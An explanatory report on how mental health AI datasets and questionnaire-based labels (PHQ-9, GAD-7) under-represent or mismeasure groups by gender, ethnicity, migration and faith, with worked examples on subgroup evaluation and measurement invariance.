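# Representation gaps in mental health data and outcome measures: gender, race, migration status and faith in AI training and evaluation

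## What do mental health AI systems learn from, and what can be missing?

A representation gap is a dataset's poor coverage of a group of people. The dataset may include too few members of the group, may not record who belongs to it, or may use questions and variables that capture their experience poorly. Such gaps matter to artificial intelligence (AI) in mental health because developers build their systems from existing clinical records, therapy transcripts, social media posts, trial results and questionnaire scores, then test them on more data of the same sort. If the data cover women, an ethnic minority, refugees or religious people poorly, a system may also serve them poorly, and the usual tests may not show it. The evidence on whether this happens in practice is mixed.

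### The systems and their data

*AI Applications Integrating Legal and Regulatory Perspectives in Mental Health*, a systematic review of 35 studies from 2013 to 2024, gives a rough picture of what researchers build. Fourteen of the studies used language processing, nine used sensors in phones or wearable devices, seven dealt with chatbots and five combined several kinds of data. Another large group of models predicts risk from health records.

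*AI Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Adult Patients* (Peña-Gómez, Fradera and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk model from Sabadell, near Barcelona. The researchers linked four sources: a hospital's mental health records, a regional register of suicide attempts and high-risk suicidal thoughts, the forensic institute's list of suicide deaths, and pharmacy data. The linked data covered 112 variables for 32,661 adults. The researchers marked 2,764 patients as cases because the sources recorded a suicide attempt or a death by suicide. This yes-or-no mark is the label, which the model learns to reproduce. In training, an algorithm adjusts itself until its outputs match the labels as closely as it can. The researchers then check it on the fifth of patients they held back.

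Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model finds, and the best Sabadell model found 86%. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model ranks a random true case above a random non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect; the Sabadell model reached 0.958. Calibration is how closely the risk a model predicts matches the rate at which the event occurs. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 10% risk, about one in ten of them goes on to have the event.

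A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If it gives everyone in one group a score that is too low but keeps them in the right order, the AUC within that group does not change. But the scores are now poorly calibrated, and if a clinic acts only on scores above a fixed cutoff, sensitivity in that group also falls.

An AUC of 0.958 is very high for this task. *A cautionary tale for AI and machine learning in psychiatry* cites a model that used self-reports, records and clinicians' assessments from 1,818 emergency-department patients to predict suicide attempts within a month, with an AUC of about 0.77. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Mental Health* reports that few developers test psychiatric models on patients from elsewhere. A high AUC at one hospital is therefore weak evidence that a model will perform as well at another.

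Systems that detect mental illness from language learn from what people write or say. Early projects collected posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Such posts are plentiful, but Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems*, point out that they generally lack clinical confirmation that the writer is ill. Conversations from therapy and assessment come with better information. Malgaroli, Hull and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing for mental health interventions*, traced the labels in 102 studies of such conversations and found that 31 relied on clinicians' ratings, 29 on patients' own reports and 26 on other raters. These labels are all usually called "ground truth", a term that overstates their reliability.

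Speech datasets tend to be small. The median sample was 118 people across the 37 evaluations of voice-based screening that Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*. A much larger study, by Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, used about 2,000 recorded calls between members of a US health plan and their case managers. The case manager read out a depression questionnaire during each call. The researchers, some of whom work for the company that makes the model, masked that part of the recording and had the model estimate the questionnaire score from the rest of the conversation.

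Most chatbots now use large language models, AI systems that have learned to write answers from large amounts of text. Developers can adapt such a model with counselling conversations, but real ones are hard to get. Of the 89 clinical datasets that Mandal and colleagues reviewed, only one was suitable for generating a therapist's replies, and it holds 38 recordings from 10 people. Developers therefore use synthetic conversations, which a language model writes. The same review lists 16 collections of these, all in English or Chinese.

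*MentalChat16K* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) combines synthetic counselling dialogues with anonymised transcripts of health coaches talking to caregivers of patients in palliative or hospice care. The real clients in the dataset are therefore not typical of the people who might open a counselling app. Tests for chatbots are also narrow. Mandal and colleagues criticise existing tests for judging mainly single replies instead of longer conversations.

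### From questionnaire score to label

Many of these labels come from short questionnaires, above all the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) for depression and the GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) for anxiety. On the PHQ-9, patients rate how often nine problems have bothered them in the past two weeks, including low mood, poor sleep, tiredness, poor appetite or overeating, and thoughts of being better off dead. ELFT's *PHQ-9* (2024), a form from an NHS trust in London, has four possible answers to each question, scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total ranges from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 has seven questions and a total between 0 and 21.

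NHS Talking Therapies, England's public psychological therapy service for adults with anxiety and depression, has patients fill in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 at every session. Under NHS England's *NHS talking therapies manual*, a patient counts as a clinical case if they score 10 or more on the PHQ-9 or 8 or more on the GAD-7. The service treats a change in score as more than measurement error only if it is at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7.

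The service's reliable recovery outcome combines the two rules. The patient must start at or above the cut-off on at least one questionnaire and finish below the cut-off on both. At least one score must also have fallen by the reliable amount, and the other must not have reliably risen. (For some anxiety disorders, a more specific scale replaces the GAD-7.) A patient who goes from 12 to 9 on the PHQ-9 and from 9 to 7 on the GAD-7 finishes below both cut-offs but has not reliably recovered, because neither drop is large enough. Another who goes from 24 to 11 on the PHQ-9 has improved by more than twice the required amount but has not reliably recovered either, because 11 is still above the cut-off. NHS England's *Service standards* set a target of at least 51% of patients reaching reliable recovery.

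A developer turns scores into labels by choosing a cut-off, so that 10 or more becomes "depressed" and 9 or less becomes "not depressed". This is convenient, but it loses much of the information in the scores. Patients with scores of 0 and 9 get the same label, while patients with scores of 9 and 10 get opposite labels, although the service would put a one-point difference down to measurement error.

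NHS England warns that most people referred to the service have a raised score on one or both questionnaires, and that this does not necessarily mean they have clinical depression or generalised anxiety disorder. The maximum scores for problems with sleep, tiredness and appetite add up to 9 on the PHQ-9, whatever the cause. If the causes differ between groups, equal scores no longer indicate equal illness, which psychologists call a failure of measurement invariance. Because they considered such labels weak, Muntean-Codrea and colleagues excluded every evaluation that relied on self-report scales alone, including those using several common benchmark datasets.

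A model's estimate may sometimes be more accurate than its label. Karlin and colleagues found 42 calls in which the model's estimate and the questionnaire score were at least two severity bands apart. Clinicians who listened without knowing either result agreed with the model twice as often as with the questionnaire. This is a small sample of the most extreme disagreements, but it is a reason not to assume that the questionnaire is right whenever the two differ.

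### Three kinds of gap

Some people are absent from the data. To enter the Sabadell dataset, a patient needed repeated contact with the hospital's mental health service and at least one visit to a primary care centre. According to figures that Peña-Gómez and colleagues cite, about 50% to 80% of people who die by suicide had contact with health care in the year before their death. A model that relies on recent health records has no data from that year for the remaining 20% to 50%.

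Researchers can also create gaps by dropping participants with incomplete data. Tejavibulya, Rolison and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the future of neuroimaging predictive models in mental health*, describe this common practice, which can bias a model because data go missing more often in clinical populations. NHS England lists language and reading barriers among the reasons for missing scores in therapy services, and says people whose final scores are missing tend to have improved less.

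Datasets can also include people without recording which demographic group they belong to. *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues, 2026) followed a team in Eindhoven, the Netherlands, that built a suicide-risk model from the records of 5,044 patients. The team considered using ethnicity as a predictor but dropped it because so many entries were blank. Patients of every background stayed in the dataset, but there was no reliable way to compare the model's results between ethnic groups.

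Datasets can also miss experiences that no variable or question covers. The GAD-7 was developed to measure generalised anxiety disorder and has no question about fear or avoidance of social situations. NHS England warns that a sizeable proportion of patients with disabling social anxiety score below the GAD-7 cut-off because they avoid the situations they fear. A model trained on labels from the GAD-7 would learn to classify those patients as healthy.

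Each gap needs a different fix. Recruiting more patients does not fill in missing ethnicity data, and recording every patient's ethnicity does not capture symptoms that nobody asks about. A dataset can have several gaps at once. Karlin and colleagues, for example, had no data on race or ethnicity, and they counted conversations in other languages, mostly through an interpreter, among the errors to remove.

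### How a gap becomes an error

Training usually minimises the average error over everyone in the dataset. If 90% of patients belong to group A and 10% to group B, then:

average error = 0.9 × (error in A) + 0.1 × (error in B)

When group A makes up 90% of the training data and group B 10%, a change to the model that lowers the error in A by one point and raises it in B by five lowers the average error by 0.4 points, so training keeps the change. This trade-off arises only where the signs of illness differ between the groups. If the model also has no variable that separates the groups, it learns a pattern close to A's. Where the signs are the same, everything the model learns about group A also improves its predictions for group B, so B's small share of the data does little harm.

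Biased labels can mislead a model even when the groups are the same size. In Eindhoven, two registers in the same organisation gave different totals for suicide incidents, and clinical experts thought the numbers were low, especially for less severe cases. Suppose, though the Eindhoven study does not show this, that staff record 80% of attempts in one group and 40% in another, while the true rate is 10% in both. A model that can distinguish the groups, directly or through variables correlated with group membership, would learn risks of 8% and 4%. It would be perfectly calibrated to the records in each group, so no test on those records could reveal the error.

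A missing variable can also hide a risk. The Eindhoven records held little about patients' social lives, so the team used the number and type of contacts on file to represent "social network", and the number of primary practitioners during an admission to represent the quality of the therapeutic relationship. Hummel and colleagues report that the team knew these measures might not reflect the real thing. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients who look identical on file, 900 have a true risk of 5%, and the other 100 have a risk of 25% because of something the file omits. The model can do no better than give all 1,000 the average risk of 7%. That is slightly too high for the 900, but the true risk for the 100 is more than three times the estimate. If most of the 100 belong to one group, that group bears most of the underestimation.

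Finally, a model's outputs can shape the data used to train the next version. In Eindhoven, staff were required to complete a suicide-prevention questionnaire for every patient each year, but the team found a recent one in only 21.95% of cases, and clinicians suspected that staff often completed it only when they were already worried. One proposal was to save time by using the questionnaire only for patients the model scored as high-risk. Patients whom the model wrongly scored low would get no questionnaire, their files would show no sign of risk, and the retrained model would be even less likely to score them high.

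The clinical experts rejected the proposal, arguing that a model still in development should not replace established tools. They preferred an alert that prompts staff to give the questionnaire when the tone of a patient's daily notes declines and there is no recent questionnaire. The model has not gone into clinical use, so the loop is an inference from how retraining works, and no one has measured it there.

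### A worked example

Imagine a model that screens 10,000 patients, of whom one in ten has the condition. The numbers are invented.

| | Patients | True cases | Cases found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 900 | 720 | 80% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,000 | 760 | 76% |

A developer who publishes only the bottom row can report a respectable 76%. The model misses 60 of the 100 cases in group B, but the overall figure is only four points lower than group A's. If the model found none of the cases in group B, the overall figure would still be 72%.

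Subgroup evaluation, which means reporting performance separately for each group, reveals the 40%. It is possible only if someone has recorded who belongs to which group, however large the dataset is.

The group also has to contain enough cases. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If *p* is 40% and there are 100 cases, the margin is about 10 points, so the true sensitivity in group B is probably between 30% and 50%, clearly worse than in group A. With 10 cases, the margin is about 30 points and the range is roughly 10% to 70%, so the shortfall could be severe or modest.

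The number of cases matters here, not the number of patients. If the condition affected 1% of people instead of 10%, the same 1,000 patients in group B would supply only 10 cases. Many real datasets are even more limited. The voice datasets reviewed by Muntean-Codrea and colleagues had a median size of 118 people. In a dataset of that size, a group that made up a tenth of the sample would have about a dozen members, including healthy volunteers. Karlin and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 200 people for a robust estimate of performance.

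### Representation and accuracy

Representation means who is in the data and how well the data describe them. Having little data on a group can make a system less accurate, meaning less often right about that group's members, but only under certain conditions. Researchers therefore have to test whether representation predicts accuracy.

In the call recordings that Karlin and colleagues analysed, the size of an age group was a poor guide to how accurately its scores were predicted. The target was the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question on suicidal thoughts and runs from 0 to 24. Members aged 40 to 64 made up about half the test set (344 of 671) and had the highest average error of any age group, 4.32 points. Members aged 65 and over were the smallest group, with 144 people, and had the lowest average error, 3.62 points.

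As expected, error was higher for the 207 men, at 4.29 points, than for the 462 women, at 3.95. Error also rose with the social vulnerability of the member's neighbourhood, from 3.83 points in the least vulnerable category to 4.57 in the most vulnerable. The most vulnerable category was the smallest, with 51 people. But the least vulnerable category, with 150 people, was less than half the size of the next category up and had lower error, so size alone does not explain the increase.

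These differences are all below one point, and some are based on few people. The model had also been trained on a separate, proprietary speech dataset before it was given these calls, so the counts above do not cover all of its training data. The published AUCs do not resolve the question, because the figure reported for every subgroup in the test set, even the one with 51 people, is the same as the overall 0.81.

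## Who is counted in mental health datasets?

Karlin and colleagues could compare age groups because they knew their callers' ages. Much of the published research on mental health AI gives no ages, so readers cannot make even that comparison. Several teams have audited the field by counting what its datasets or papers disclose. They learned a good deal about the countries and languages the data come from, less about people's sex and ethnicity, and almost nothing about religion or migration.

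### Countries, languages and conditions

For their 2025 review, Mandal and colleagues searched Google Scholar and two computer science databases, found 560 records and kept 89 datasets of clinical data. The United States alone supplied 37 of the 89, and China another 17. None came from India or from any African country. Most had fewer than 200 participants. (The sizes need some care. The review's table gives 44,450 participants for WorryWords, which is a list of English words with ratings of how strongly each one suggests anxiety.)

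The table also has a column for culture, but each entry is only a country name, which reveals little about the people involved. The entry for an extended version of the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, a popular collection of recorded interviews, is "US". *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, 2026) reports that the people in the original interviews were US military veterans and volunteers who answered online advertisements in California. A shared language can also hide differences. Mandal and colleagues cite a study in which language models' success at detecting depression varied between regional dialects of Malay. Their table has no column for participants' age, sex or ethnicity, so readers cannot tell from it whether, for example, these datasets include few women.

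The table lists 50 of the 89 datasets as private, 17 as open to approved researchers and only 22 as public. Most of the public ones hold brain scans or recordings of the brain's electrical activity. There is good reason to restrict access, since voices and faces identify people, but the restrictions mean that for most clinical datasets only the team that collected the data can check who is in them.

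Most of the text and speech data are in English. It was the only language in 89 of the 102 studies of therapy and assessment conversations that Malgaroli and colleagues reviewed. Bleuze found English data in 153 of 201 studies that used language models to detect mental illness. In 75 of those 153, the researchers never mentioned that the data were in English, so Bleuze inferred it from the models and datasets they used.

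The conditions covered vary with the source of the data. Schizophrenia, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) dominate the clinical datasets. Two-thirds of the studies in Bleuze's review used posts from social media or forums. Of these 201 studies, 148 covered depression and only 11 covered schizophrenia and related disorders. *A Survey on Mental Health Datasets and Resources*, by Gong, Dai and colleagues, examined 229 datasets from 2001 to 2025 and likewise found that depression and suicidality were covered far more often than other conditions.

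Gong and colleagues argue that Reddit and Twitter data overrepresent people who are young, speak English and are willing to discuss their mental health online. They infer this from who uses the platforms rather than from a count of the people in the datasets, which would be hard to produce because such datasets rarely include ages or ethnicities. The way researchers build these datasets makes the argument plausible. Bleuze describes a well-known one, from a series of competitions called eRisk, that began with 892 Reddit users. Users counted as depressed only if they plainly stated a diagnosis, as in "I was diagnosed with depression" rather than "I think I have depression". The 137 people who met this criterion had therefore seen someone who could diagnose them and had chosen to disclose the diagnosis online.

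Both steps are harder for some people than for others. Gong and colleagues point out that disclosure varies with stigma and access to care. The remaining 755 users formed the healthy comparison group, including some who posted in a depression forum without stating a diagnosis. A depressed person who had never managed to see a doctor could therefore be labelled as not depressed. If such people are more common in one ethnic group, the labels will be less accurate for that group.

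Few clinical datasets follow people over time. Mandal and colleagues call this a critical gap but do not count the datasets affected. Gong and colleagues describe most clinical interview datasets as one-time snapshots, whereas some Reddit collections hold months or years of a user's posts. These longer records usually lack the more reliable diagnoses found in clinical interview datasets. With a single snapshot, researchers cannot tell which groups later recovered or dropped out of treatment.

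### What researchers disclose

Bleuze's review, which covers studies published from 2019 to 2024, also examines what researchers write about bias. It divides model development into five steps: choosing the problem, collecting data, defining the outcome, building the model and planning for its use. For each study, Bleuze collected every sentence about bias or clinical usefulness and assigned it to a step.

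Researchers raised at least one such issue in 164 of the 201 studies. Data collection came up most often, in 107 studies, followed by model building (69), choice of problem (60), definition of the outcome (45) and use after development (31). Researchers discussed only one of these steps in 77 studies and all of them in five.

These figures make the field look better than it is. Bleuze counted sentences in which researchers admitted to a bias as well as those in which they claimed to have fixed one. The most common concern about data, raised in 60 studies, was class imbalance, which means having far more examples of one label than another, such as many healthy people and few ill ones. Correcting that imbalance does not ensure that a dataset includes any women.

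In 52 studies, the researchers mentioned that the people in the data might not match the people the system was for. Only 43 studies included any demographic information about their participants, so at least nine teams raised the problem without giving readers any way to judge it. In 122 studies, the researchers did not state how many people the data came from.

Much of this demographic information is missing because the data come from social media, where researchers often do not know who is writing. That excuse is weaker for therapy sessions and clinical interviews. Malgaroli and colleagues excluded social media and medical records from their review, yet only 40 of the 102 papers they reviewed (39%) included demographic information. Some of the other papers used anonymised message logs, but most of the conversations in the review took place in live therapy or assessments, where someone could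 have asked participants for these details.

Reporting was better in research on adolescents. Sharma, Yaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Adolescents’ Mental Health Care*, reviewed 88 papers on people aged 10 to 19. According to their table, 44 papers reported participants' sex and 34 (39%) reported race or ethnicity, although their discussion puts the second figure at under a third. Twenty papers gave no sample size.

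For comparison, *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (Otokiti, Shih and Williams, 2025) covers clinical AI across all of medicine. It reports a total of 390 studies, although the counts in its results table add up to 396. Sixty-one of those, or 15%, disclosed the racial or ethnic make-up of the training data.

*Race, Ethnicity, and Other Cultural Background Factors*, a review of trials of online therapy for depression, cites an older audit by Mak and colleagues of 379 clinical trials funded by the US National Institute of Mental Health. The table shows what share of studies in each audit reported each characteristic.

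| Audit | Studies | Sex or gender | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleuze | 201 studies using language models to detect mental illness, 2019–2024 | 16% | 5% |
| Sharma and colleagues | 88 papers on AI in adolescent mental health | 50% | 39% |
| Otokiti and colleagues | 396 studies of clinical AI in all of medicine | 69% | 15% |
| Mak and colleagues | 379 US-funded mental health trials, 1995–2004 | 92% | 48% |

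Mental health AI is not consistently worse than the rest of medical AI at reporting race or ethnicity. The adolescent papers reported it more than twice as often as the medical studies did, and the language-model studies about a third as often. Geography probably explains part of the difference. In the audit by Otokiti and colleagues, 39 of the 70 US studies disclosed race or ethnicity (56%), compared with 22 of the 326 studies from elsewhere (7%). Race is a routine field on American medical forms, and researchers in other countries may not have had the data to report.

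Trials from the 1990s and early 2000s reported sex and race more often than any of these sets of AI studies. The same review of online therapy cites a meta-analysis by Polo and colleagues, which found that the share of trials of psychotherapy for depression reporting race or ethnicity rose from 16% to 55% over 36 years. The review attributes the rise to new guidelines, including a 1994 policy of the US National Institutes of Health on including women and minorities. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but other changes over those decades may also have contributed.

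All the AI percentages call for caution because these audits mostly count papers, and many papers reuse the same few datasets. If 20 teams train models on one undocumented collection of Reddit posts, the audits count the same missing documentation 20 times. A paper may also omit details that the dataset's creators published elsewhere.

### The characteristics researchers record

Researchers report age and sex or gender far more often than other characteristics. In Bleuze's audit, 35 studies gave participants' ages, 32 their sex or gender, 11 their race, ethnicity or cultural background and nine their education. Another nine gave details such as marital status, income or further medical information. Bleuze does not list religion or migration status among the reported characteristics, though one or two studies could have included them in that last group of details.

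Reluctance to ask personal questions does not fully explain this gap, since more than half of the adolescent papers included social details beyond sex and race. Sharma and colleagues list parents' marital status, household income, criminal records, a mother's history of depression and neighbourhood deprivation, but not religion or migration status.

Gender identity is hard to count because researchers seldom separate it from sex. Bleuze treats "sex or gender" as one field, as most forms do. Sharma and colleagues looked for the distinction and found no paper that examined anything specific to gender. A column of "male" and "female" may record sex at birth, legal sex or a receptionist's assumption, so a transgender patient could appear under either heading. The exceptions tend to be datasets that researchers built around a particular group. Gong and colleagues mention, for example, one about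 suicidal thoughts among LGB teenagers and a study of women veterans.

The pattern is similar for migration. Park, Saleem and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning applications in studying mental health among immigrants*, searched for machine-learning studies of mental health that focused exclusively on migrants, refugees or ethnic minorities, and included 13, five of them about refugees. The true number is probably higher, because the team screened only the 100 most relevant records from one of its four databases and 280 from another. The count also excludes studies of the general population that included migrants, even if they used a national health dataset containing thousands of them. If such a dataset had no field for country of birth, researchers could not identify the migrants in it.

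### "Asian", "other" and "unknown"

Even when a dataset has a field for ethnicity, someone has to decide which categories go in it. Park and colleagues mention a rapid review by Maslej and colleagues of how machine-learning studies define race, but the review covered only major depression.

Sharma and colleagues found inconsistent labels in the adolescent papers, including "Japanese", "Chinese", "Indian", "Malay", "Asian", "Asian-American" and "Oriental". A participant recorded as "Asian" cannot later be reclassified as Japanese or Indian, so anyone combining these studies has to use the broadest label and lose the detail that the more careful teams collected.

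The category "Asian" covers people who may describe distress quite differently. Mandal and colleagues cite research that people with depression in South Asian cultures often attribute it to supernatural or moral causes, and that Cambodians with anxiety describe "limb blockage", a tightness or soreness in the arms and legs. They also cite evidence that anxiety in East and Southeast Asia more often stems from embarrassment. These are sweeping generalisations too, and the studies behind them mostly compare an Asian group with a Western one, so they do not show how much Asian groups differ from one another. But they are reason enough to doubt that a result for "Asian" patients applies equally to a Cambodian refugee and an Indian engineer.

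Some researchers use even fewer categories. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, a study of models that predict how people with psychosis respond to treatment, compares White patients with non-White ones. Merging small groups may create a group big enough to give a stable result, but the average can hide a failure in one of the merged groups.

The meaning of "other" also depends on which categories the form lists. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*, a study of emergency care at nine US hospitals, uses a typical American list: American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black or African American, Hispanic, White, other, and "unable to obtain or unknown". A patient from an Iranian family has no obvious place and could be recorded as White, Asian or other. If the hospitals added a Middle Eastern category, the "other" group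 would shrink and its mix of patients would change. Researchers can therefore infer little about "other" patients at one hospital from a finding about "other" patients at another.

Researchers often treat the last category on that list, "unable to obtain or unknown", as missing data and drop the people in it. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 patients: 700 White, 100 Black and 200 with no entry. The true share of Black patients is between 10%, if none of the 200 is Black, and 30%, if all of them are. A researcher who drops the 200 will report 12.5%, which is correct only if 12.5% of them are Black too.

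Patients whose race is not recorded probably differ from other patients. Staff may have skipped the question because the patient arrived in crisis or spoke little English. Other patients refuse to answer because they distrust the service or because none of the options fits. Some of these reasons could also affect their care. Sharma and colleagues cite research in which suicide prediction models brought less benefit and more risk to patients of unknown race, and to Black and American Indian or Alaska Native patients, than to White, Hispanic and Asian patients. If the researchers had excluded patients of unknown race, they would have missed one of the groups that the models served worst.

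Malgaroli and colleagues recommend a simple check before anyone removes or fills in missing data. Researchers should compare people who have the data with people who do not, using the standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = (average in one group − average in the other) / standard deviation

Suppose patients with a recorded ethnicity average 12 on the PHQ-9 and those without one average 15. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, is 6, patients with no recorded ethnicity score half a standard deviation higher, indicating more severe depression. Dropping them would leave a dataset whose patients are, on average, less depressed than the clinic's patients as a whole.

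### Missing reports and skewed samples

Low reporting rates show only that readers cannot check whether the data leave people out. Researchers who publish nothing about ethnicity may still have a diverse mix of participants.

In the psychosis study, the researchers did report that 71% of their sample of people with established schizophrenia was male. Their models generally performed better for men even though sex was an input, which they suggest may be due to the shortage of women. They also suggest that some of the errors in a second sample, of people in their first episode of psychosis, may instead have occurred because more women responded to treatment than the model predicted. Reporting the sex imbalance did not correct it, but it allows readers to weigh these explanations.

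Whether 71% is a skew depends on the share of men among the patients for whom the model is intended, which need not be half. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that participants were mostly White in the 34 papers on adolescents that reported ethnicity, which would reflect the population of some towns but not that of London. Participants in the other 54 papers might be more or less diverse, and a large share of the research came from China and South Korea, where a mostly White sample would be very unlikely.

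A sample can match the population exactly and still include too few members of a small group to test a model on. In a representative dataset of 200 people, a minority that makes up 2% of the population would have about four members. Malgaroli and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers may need to over-sample such groups, which means recruiting more of their members than their share of the population. The dataset then no longer mirrors the population, so researchers have to weight each group back to its true share before reporting an overall figure.

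## Do depression and anxiety questionnaires measure the same thing in every group?

The same questionnaire may work differently in different groups, so a dataset's labels can be wrong for some groups even if the dataset includes every group in the right numbers and records who belongs to each. Psychologists have tested the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7 for this problem in more than 20 countries. Most results suggest that the questionnaires work the same way across groups, but there are exceptions, and the tests cannot detect some kinds of error.

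### What the tests check

Nobody can observe directly how depressed a person is. Psychologists estimate it from the answers, usually with a one-factor model, which assumes that a single hidden quantity, severity, drives the answers to all the questions:

item score = intercept + loading × severity + error

If average severity counts as zero, the intercept is the expected score of a person of average severity. The loading is how much the expected score rises with each unit of severity. The error is everything else that affects the answer. For example, *Translation, cultural adaptation, and validation of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 in Kinyarwanda* describes a trial of both questionnaires with migrants and refugees in clinics in the American Midwest, where a few participants blamed noise from their housing or busy roads for their trouble sleeping. Noise that disturbs one person's sleep is part of the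 error. But if most members of a group live beside busy roads, they will score higher on the sleep question at every level of depression, and the intercept for that question will be higher in their group.

Measurement invariance means that people with the same severity get the same expected score whatever group they belong to. Researchers test for it in stages. At each stage, they require more of the equation linking severity to scores to be identical in every group, and they check how much worse the model fits the data.

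| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of factors and the questions that belong to each | The structure of the questionnaire, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Correlations with other measures, and amounts of change |
| Scalar, or strong | The intercepts as well | Group averages |
| Strict | The amount of error as well | Individual scores, with equal precision in each group |

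A questionnaire can fail at any level. *Screening instruments for antenatal and postpartum mental health disorders in migrant women* describes a configural failure, in which the established models of another depression scale, the CES-D, fitted migrant women's answers poorly. The scale worked the same way for migrants and non-migrants only after the researchers found a new grouping of the questions.

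Suppose the tiredness question has a loading of 0.5 in one group and 0.2 in another, which is a metric failure. The same one-unit drop in severity then lowers the tiredness score by 0.5 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, so treatment looks less effective in the second group. In a scalar failure, the loadings match but one group's intercept is lower, say by 0.3. Its members score 0.3 lower at every severity, so changes in score remain comparable between groups but averages do not.

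Differential item functioning is the same problem in a single question, where equally ill people from different groups answer that question differently. If only a few questions have this problem, researchers can let those vary between groups and keep the rest equal, which they call partial invariance. The standard for partial invariance can be lenient. Zhou, Xu and Rief (2020), in *Are comparisons of mental disorders between Chinese and German students possible?*, required only two questions per factor to match.

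Researchers usually test each requirement with the comparative fit index (CFI), on which 1 is the best score. If the CFI falls by more than 0.01 when they add a requirement, they conclude that the requirement does not hold. A questionnaire can therefore pass even if small differences between groups remain.

### How two points can change a label

Suppose two patients are equally depressed. Patient A answers the PHQ-9 as the model predicts and scores 11. Patient B has the same symptoms but thinks tiredness and poor appetite are hardly worth mentioning, rates each one point lower, and scores 9. With a cut-off of 10, only patient A counts as a case.

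If only patient B under-reports, the error is noise. But if B's group typically under-reports in the same way, everyone in it who should score 10 or 11 is labelled "not depressed". A model that can distinguish the groups will learn this bias, as with under-recorded suicide attempts, and testing it against more PHQ-9 scores will not expose the error. If the model cannot distinguish them, it will be trained on conflicting labels for the same symptoms, so its predictions will fall somewhere in between and underestimate depression in both groups.

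The bias also affects outcomes. After treatment, A's score falls from 17 to 11 and B's falls from 15 to 9. Both have improved by 6 points, which NHS Talking Therapies counts as a reliable change, and they are still equally ill. But only B finishes below the cut-off and can count as recovered. A constant two-point shift doesn't affect the change in score, but it does affect the final score. Researchers can therefore compare average improvement between groups if metric invariance holds, but they need at least scalar invariance to compare recovery rates.

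### The PHQ-9 in ethnic minorities and migrants

The strongest evidence on ethnicity comes from Amsterdam. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* (Galenkamp, Stronks and colleagues, 2017) used data from the HELIUS health survey on 23,182 adults of Dutch, South Asian Surinamese, African Surinamese, Ghanaian, Turkish or Moroccan origin. The smallest group had 2,444 people, far more than most mental health datasets have in total.

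Galenkamp and colleagues found that the PHQ-9 met every level of measurement invariance, including strict invariance, in both men and women. They then checked whether ethnicity still predicted the answer to each question after accounting for severity. Ethnicity explained at most 1.5% of the remaining variation, for women's answers about loss of interest, which was below the 2% threshold for flagging a question. Neither the language of the form nor an interviewer's help made a notable difference.

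This result matters because the groups' scores were far apart. Among women, 26.4% of those of Turkish origin scored above 9, compared with 8.5% of those of Dutch origin. Among men, the figures were 18.8% and 5.8%. Galenkamp and colleagues conclude that the gap reflects real differences in depression. If they are right, a developer who lowered the Turkish-origin group's scores to correct for assumed bias in the questionnaire would hide real illness.

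This pass depends on which measure of fit is used. A chi-square test, which checks for any difference at all, found statistically significant differences between the groups at every stage. Galenkamp and colleagues reasonably gave this little weight because, in samples this large, the test often rejects models that fit well. But they also point out that the usual CFI limits come from simulations that compared at most two groups at once, and HELIUS had six.

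An earlier Dutch study, *Measurement invariance with respect to ethnicity of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* (Baas, Cramer and colleagues, 2011), analysed data on 1,772 primary care patients at high risk of depression. The PHQ-9 was invariant between Surinamese and Dutch women but only partially invariant between Surinamese and Dutch men, because of the question on moving or speaking slowly, or being unusually restless. Surinamese men reported this symptom only at a higher level of depression than Dutch men did, but their scores on it then rose more steeply as depression worsened.

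The bias may come from the question's wording, which asks about two opposite problems at once. People found it very hard to answer when the HELIUS team tried it out, so the team split it into two questions and merged the answers afterwards. Galenkamp and colleagues suggest this may be why they found no bias. If so, the problem would be easy to fix. However, the split also means that HELIUS did not test quite the same form that most clinics use.

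*Cross-cultural validation of the German and Turkish versions of the PHQ-9* (Reich, Rief and colleagues, 2018) separated the effect of language from that of ethnicity. It compared 116 Turkish immigrants in Germany who completed the form in Turkish with 191 who completed it in German, and then compared those 191 with 1,670 Germans with no migration background. The questions on loss of interest, sleep, energy and appetite worked differently in the two languages. The questions on appetite and concentration worked differently between the two groups who used the German form. On those two questions, Turkish immigrants chose the top two answers, "more than half the days" and "nearly every day", at lower levels of depression than Germans with no migration background did.

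Excluding the biased questions hardly changed the result. The Turkish-language group was 1.04 standard deviations more depressed than the German-language group with all nine questions, and 1.03 with only the unbiased ones. Reich and colleagues suggest that biases in opposite directions may have cancelled out. The estimate is uncertain because the Turkish-language group was small and 57% of its members were psychiatric inpatients, compared with 5% of the immigrants who used the German form.

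When biases in individual questions cancel out in the total score, a label based on that total is protected. The biases can still affect a model that takes the nine answers as separate inputs, or one that learns to detect a single symptom such as poor sleep. Developers who use individual answers therefore need evidence that those questions measure the same thing in every group, even where the total is sound.

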